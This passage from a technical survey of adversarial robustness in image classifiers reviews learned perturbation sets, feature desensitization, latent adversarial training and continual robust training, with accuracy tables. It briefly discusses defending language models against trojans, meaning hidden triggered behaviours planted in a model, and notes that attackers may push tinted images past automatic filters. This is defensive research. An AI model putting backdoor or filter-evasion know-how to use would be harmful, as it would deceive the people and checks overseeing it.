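GAT was trained and tested on the same kinds of change, so these results don't show how it handles new ones. PAT was trained on none of them and scored 17.5%, even lower than the PGD model. The attack is allowed to shift the hue by any amount, which can make an image look very different and put it far outside PAT's perceptual limit.

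### Learning the changes from examples

Fog or a change in the direction of light is hard to write as a formula, but a developer can often collect pictures of the same scene with and without it. Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning*, trained a generator on such pairs. Their generator is a conditional variational autoencoder, which has an encoder and a decoder. During training, the encoder compares the two images in a pair and summarises the difference as a short list of numbers, z. The decoder g then rebuilds the altered image from the original and z. Once the generator works, the developer lets the attacker choose z within a limit:

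S(x) = { g(z, x) : ‖z‖₂ ≤ ε }

PGD can search this set by taking steps on z. The attacker might find a code that produces fog the classifier fails on, even if no training picture contains that exact fog.

A learned set can fail to match real alterations, so Wong and Kolter defined two tests for it. First, every real altered image should be close to some member of the set, which makes the set suitable for attacks. Second, real alterations should be likely when the developer draws z at random, which makes the set suitable for producing varied training images. They prove that a sufficiently well-trained autoencoder passes both tests, though they note that the best values in the theory may not be achievable in practice.

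For CIFAR-10, they learned the set from 12 corruptions, including blur and weather effects, at the highest severity. They held back three others, one from each family. The last column of the table shows accuracy under the worst change in the learned set, at a limit that covers about half of the real corruptions.

| Training on CIFAR-10 | Clean | 12 known corruptions | 3 held-back corruptions | Worst case in learned set |
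|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 67.0% | 68.1% | 17.8% |
| ℓ∞ adversarial, extra unlabelled images | 89.7% | 71.2% | 80.3% | 50.7% |
| On the corrupted images themselves | 90.6% | 87.7% | 85.0% | 37.2% |
| On random samples from the learned set | 94.5% | 90.5% | 89.6% | 63.3% |
| Adversarial, learned set | 94.6% | 90.3% | 89.9% | 66.1% |

Adversarial training on the learned set lowered clean accuracy by just over half a point, far less than the other fixes did, and gave the best result on the held-back corruptions. Training on random samples did almost as well at this limit, but at a larger limit adversarial training was clearly better, at 55.6% against 43.4%. The ℓ∞-trained model also beat the ordinary one on every measure except clean accuracy, so pixel-based training helps against some natural changes.

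Those held-back corruptions belong to the same families as the known ones, so they are a mild test of how well a model handles new corruptions. In the last column, the same generator defines both the training set and the test, so failures on kinds of fog it can't produce would not lower the score.

Wong and Kolter also learned lighting changes from about 1,000 scenes, each photographed under 25 kinds of light. They trained models to label the material at each point in a picture. Under the worst lighting in the learned set, the adversarially trained model reached 35.4% accuracy, compared with 27.1% for a model trained directly on all the photographs. On ordinary photographs with varied lighting, the adversarially trained model did worse, at 41.7% compared with 45.2%. Collecting paired images is practical for lighting changes, but much less so for changes no one has thought of yet.

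### Making attacked features look clean

Another approach keeps the pixel limit but changes what the model learns from the attacked images. *Adversarial Feature Desensitization* (Bashivan, Bayat and colleagues, 2020) trains a second network, the discriminator, to distinguish the deep features of clean images from those of attacked ones. The classifier learns to label clean images correctly and to produce features for attacked images that the discriminator classifies as clean. If the discriminator can't distinguish the two groups, the classifier's last layer should treat them alike.

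The method draws on a theorem about moving a classifier from one collection of images to another. It says that

error on attacked images ≤ error on clean images + ½ · distance between the two sets of features + a constant

The discriminator estimates this distance. Bashivan and colleagues argue that reducing an upper bound should protect against a wider range of attacks than PGD training, which lowers the loss on the examples the attack finds. But their estimate of the distance also comes from examples found with PGD. A stronger attack can produce a different collection of features that the discriminator was not trained on.

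| ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 | Clean | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 85.9% | 40.1% | 36.1% |
| TRADES | 81.9% | 53.3% | 43.5% |
| Feature desensitization | 86.0% | 59.4% | 37.3% |

The best version of the method beat TRADES by six points under PGD attacks but trailed it by six points under AutoAttack, where it was hardly better than PGD training. This large gap suggests that the method partly masks gradients. It took 31% longer than PGD training and 4% longer than TRADES. Although the method focuses on deep features, it has no demonstrated benefit against restyling or recolouring, because all nine attacks in the study use pixel distances.

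### Perturbing the activations directly

Latent adversarial training puts the perturbation inside the network. Suppose f stands for the early layers and g for the later ones, so that the model's output is g(f(x)). The attacker now looks for

max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of loss(g(f(x) + δ), y)

and the weight update lowers this loss. The attack steps are cheaper than in PGD training because they run only through the later layers. The method also suits language models, whose inputs are words. An attacker can't change a word by a small gradient step but can change the activations that it produces.

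*Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (2024) applied latent adversarial training, which dates from 2018, to failures for which developers have no examples. These were classes of attack absent from training and trojans, which are hidden behaviours that someone has planted in a model and that a particular trigger in the input sets off. The paper reports that the method improved robustness to both in image classification, language understanding and text generation. This can work if different inputs cause a failure by disturbing the same activations. Training against the disturbance then covers all those inputs, and the developer doesn't need to know the trigger.

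The same paper found that robustness techniques sometimes made models more vulnerable to new failures, so developers can't assume that latent training is harmless where it doesn't help.

A perturbed activation may not correspond to any real input. Suppose an early layer turns a two-pixel image (x₁, x₂) into three activations, (x₁, x₂, x₁ + x₂). The image (0.5, 0.2) gives (0.5, 0.2, 0.7). Latent training may raise the third value alone to 0.9, but no image can produce (0.5, 0.2, 0.9), because the third activation always equals the sum of the other two. Xu and colleagues had the same problem when their style attack required negative activations, which their encoder never produces.

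Latent adversarial training can still help even if it includes activations that no real image produces. If the later layers gave the right answer for every activation within ε of f(x), they would also be right for every real image whose activations fell in that range. Interval propagation, the certification method, relies on similar reasoning and also includes impossible values. But latent training only searches the range, so it can't guarantee the right answer throughout it. It may also reduce clean accuracy by training on activations that never occur, and a strong tint can move real activations further than ε, outside the range covered in training.

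The limit ε on latent perturbations has no fixed meaning, because its effect depends on the scale of the activations. If training doubles all the activations at the chosen layer and halves the weights applied to them, every prediction stays the same, but a perturbation of size ε has only half its former effect. The model would then look more robust to latent attacks without being more robust to altered images. Normalising the activations can prevent this problem, but developers still need to test the model on real altered inputs.

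### Updating the defence when a new attack appears

All these methods choose S(x) before training. Dai and colleagues proposed continual adaptive robustness, in which the developer adds to S(x) as new attacks appear. Each time, the developer trains the existing model further so that it resists the new attack without losing its resistance to the old ones. Retraining from scratch would be slow, and training only on the newest attack could undo earlier gains, as Xu and colleagues' results with different training attacks suggest.

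According to Talluri, a 2025 paper by Dai and colleagues developed this into continual robust training, which adds a penalty on the logits. They tested it on more than 100 combinations of attacks and found that it helped models stay resistant to earlier attacks. However, all of the attacks came from a fixed list, and the method offers no guarantee against kinds of attack outside that list.

With this approach, the first victims of a new attack may have no protection. The developer has to notice the attack, reproduce it and retrain the model before the attack does much harm. Talluri points out that no academic laboratory monitors deployed systems for such changes on a large scale, so it is unclear how often new attacks would appear or how quickly developers could respond.

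In his 2026 review, he still ranks robustness to the worst of many attacks as the most important gap in the field, and claims that no architecture resists pixel, spatial and semantic attacks at once. The review covers only nine sources, so he may have missed a counterexample, but the results for PAT and GAT support the general point.

### Is a wider set enough?

Each of these extensions still omits some changes from the set it trains against. MSD leaves out large rotations, GAT leaves out texture changes, and a learned set leaves out whatever its generator can't produce. PAT's poor result under chains of semantic changes shows that this is a practical problem, even for a method designed to generalise.

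Defenders of wider sets can reply that a model only needs to resist the changes attackers are likely to use, not every conceivable image. Training on one set can also help somewhat against changes outside it. PAT improved resistance to bending and recolouring without training on either attack, and learned corruptions helped with three corruptions that the generator had not seen. An attacker who needs a picture to look unaltered also has limited freedom. People noticed the changes in all six attacks that Fazlija and colleagues tested, so a set based on human perception could cover much of what such an attacker can do.

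That reply is weaker when the attacker doesn't need to hide the change. Someone trying to get a banned picture past an automatic filter may not care that it has an obvious purple tint, as long as people can still see what it shows.

Even when a wider set of changes covers the likely attacks, current models don't handle it reliably. On CIFAR-10, PAT and GAT models failed on most images when the attacker could search the full set of changes they were trained against. In Hsiung and colleagues' tests of ten leading RobustBench models, the rank correlations between AutoAttack and composite-attack scores were only 0.36 and 0.38, so a developer can't use a model's position on the pixel leaderboard to predict how well it will handle the wider set.
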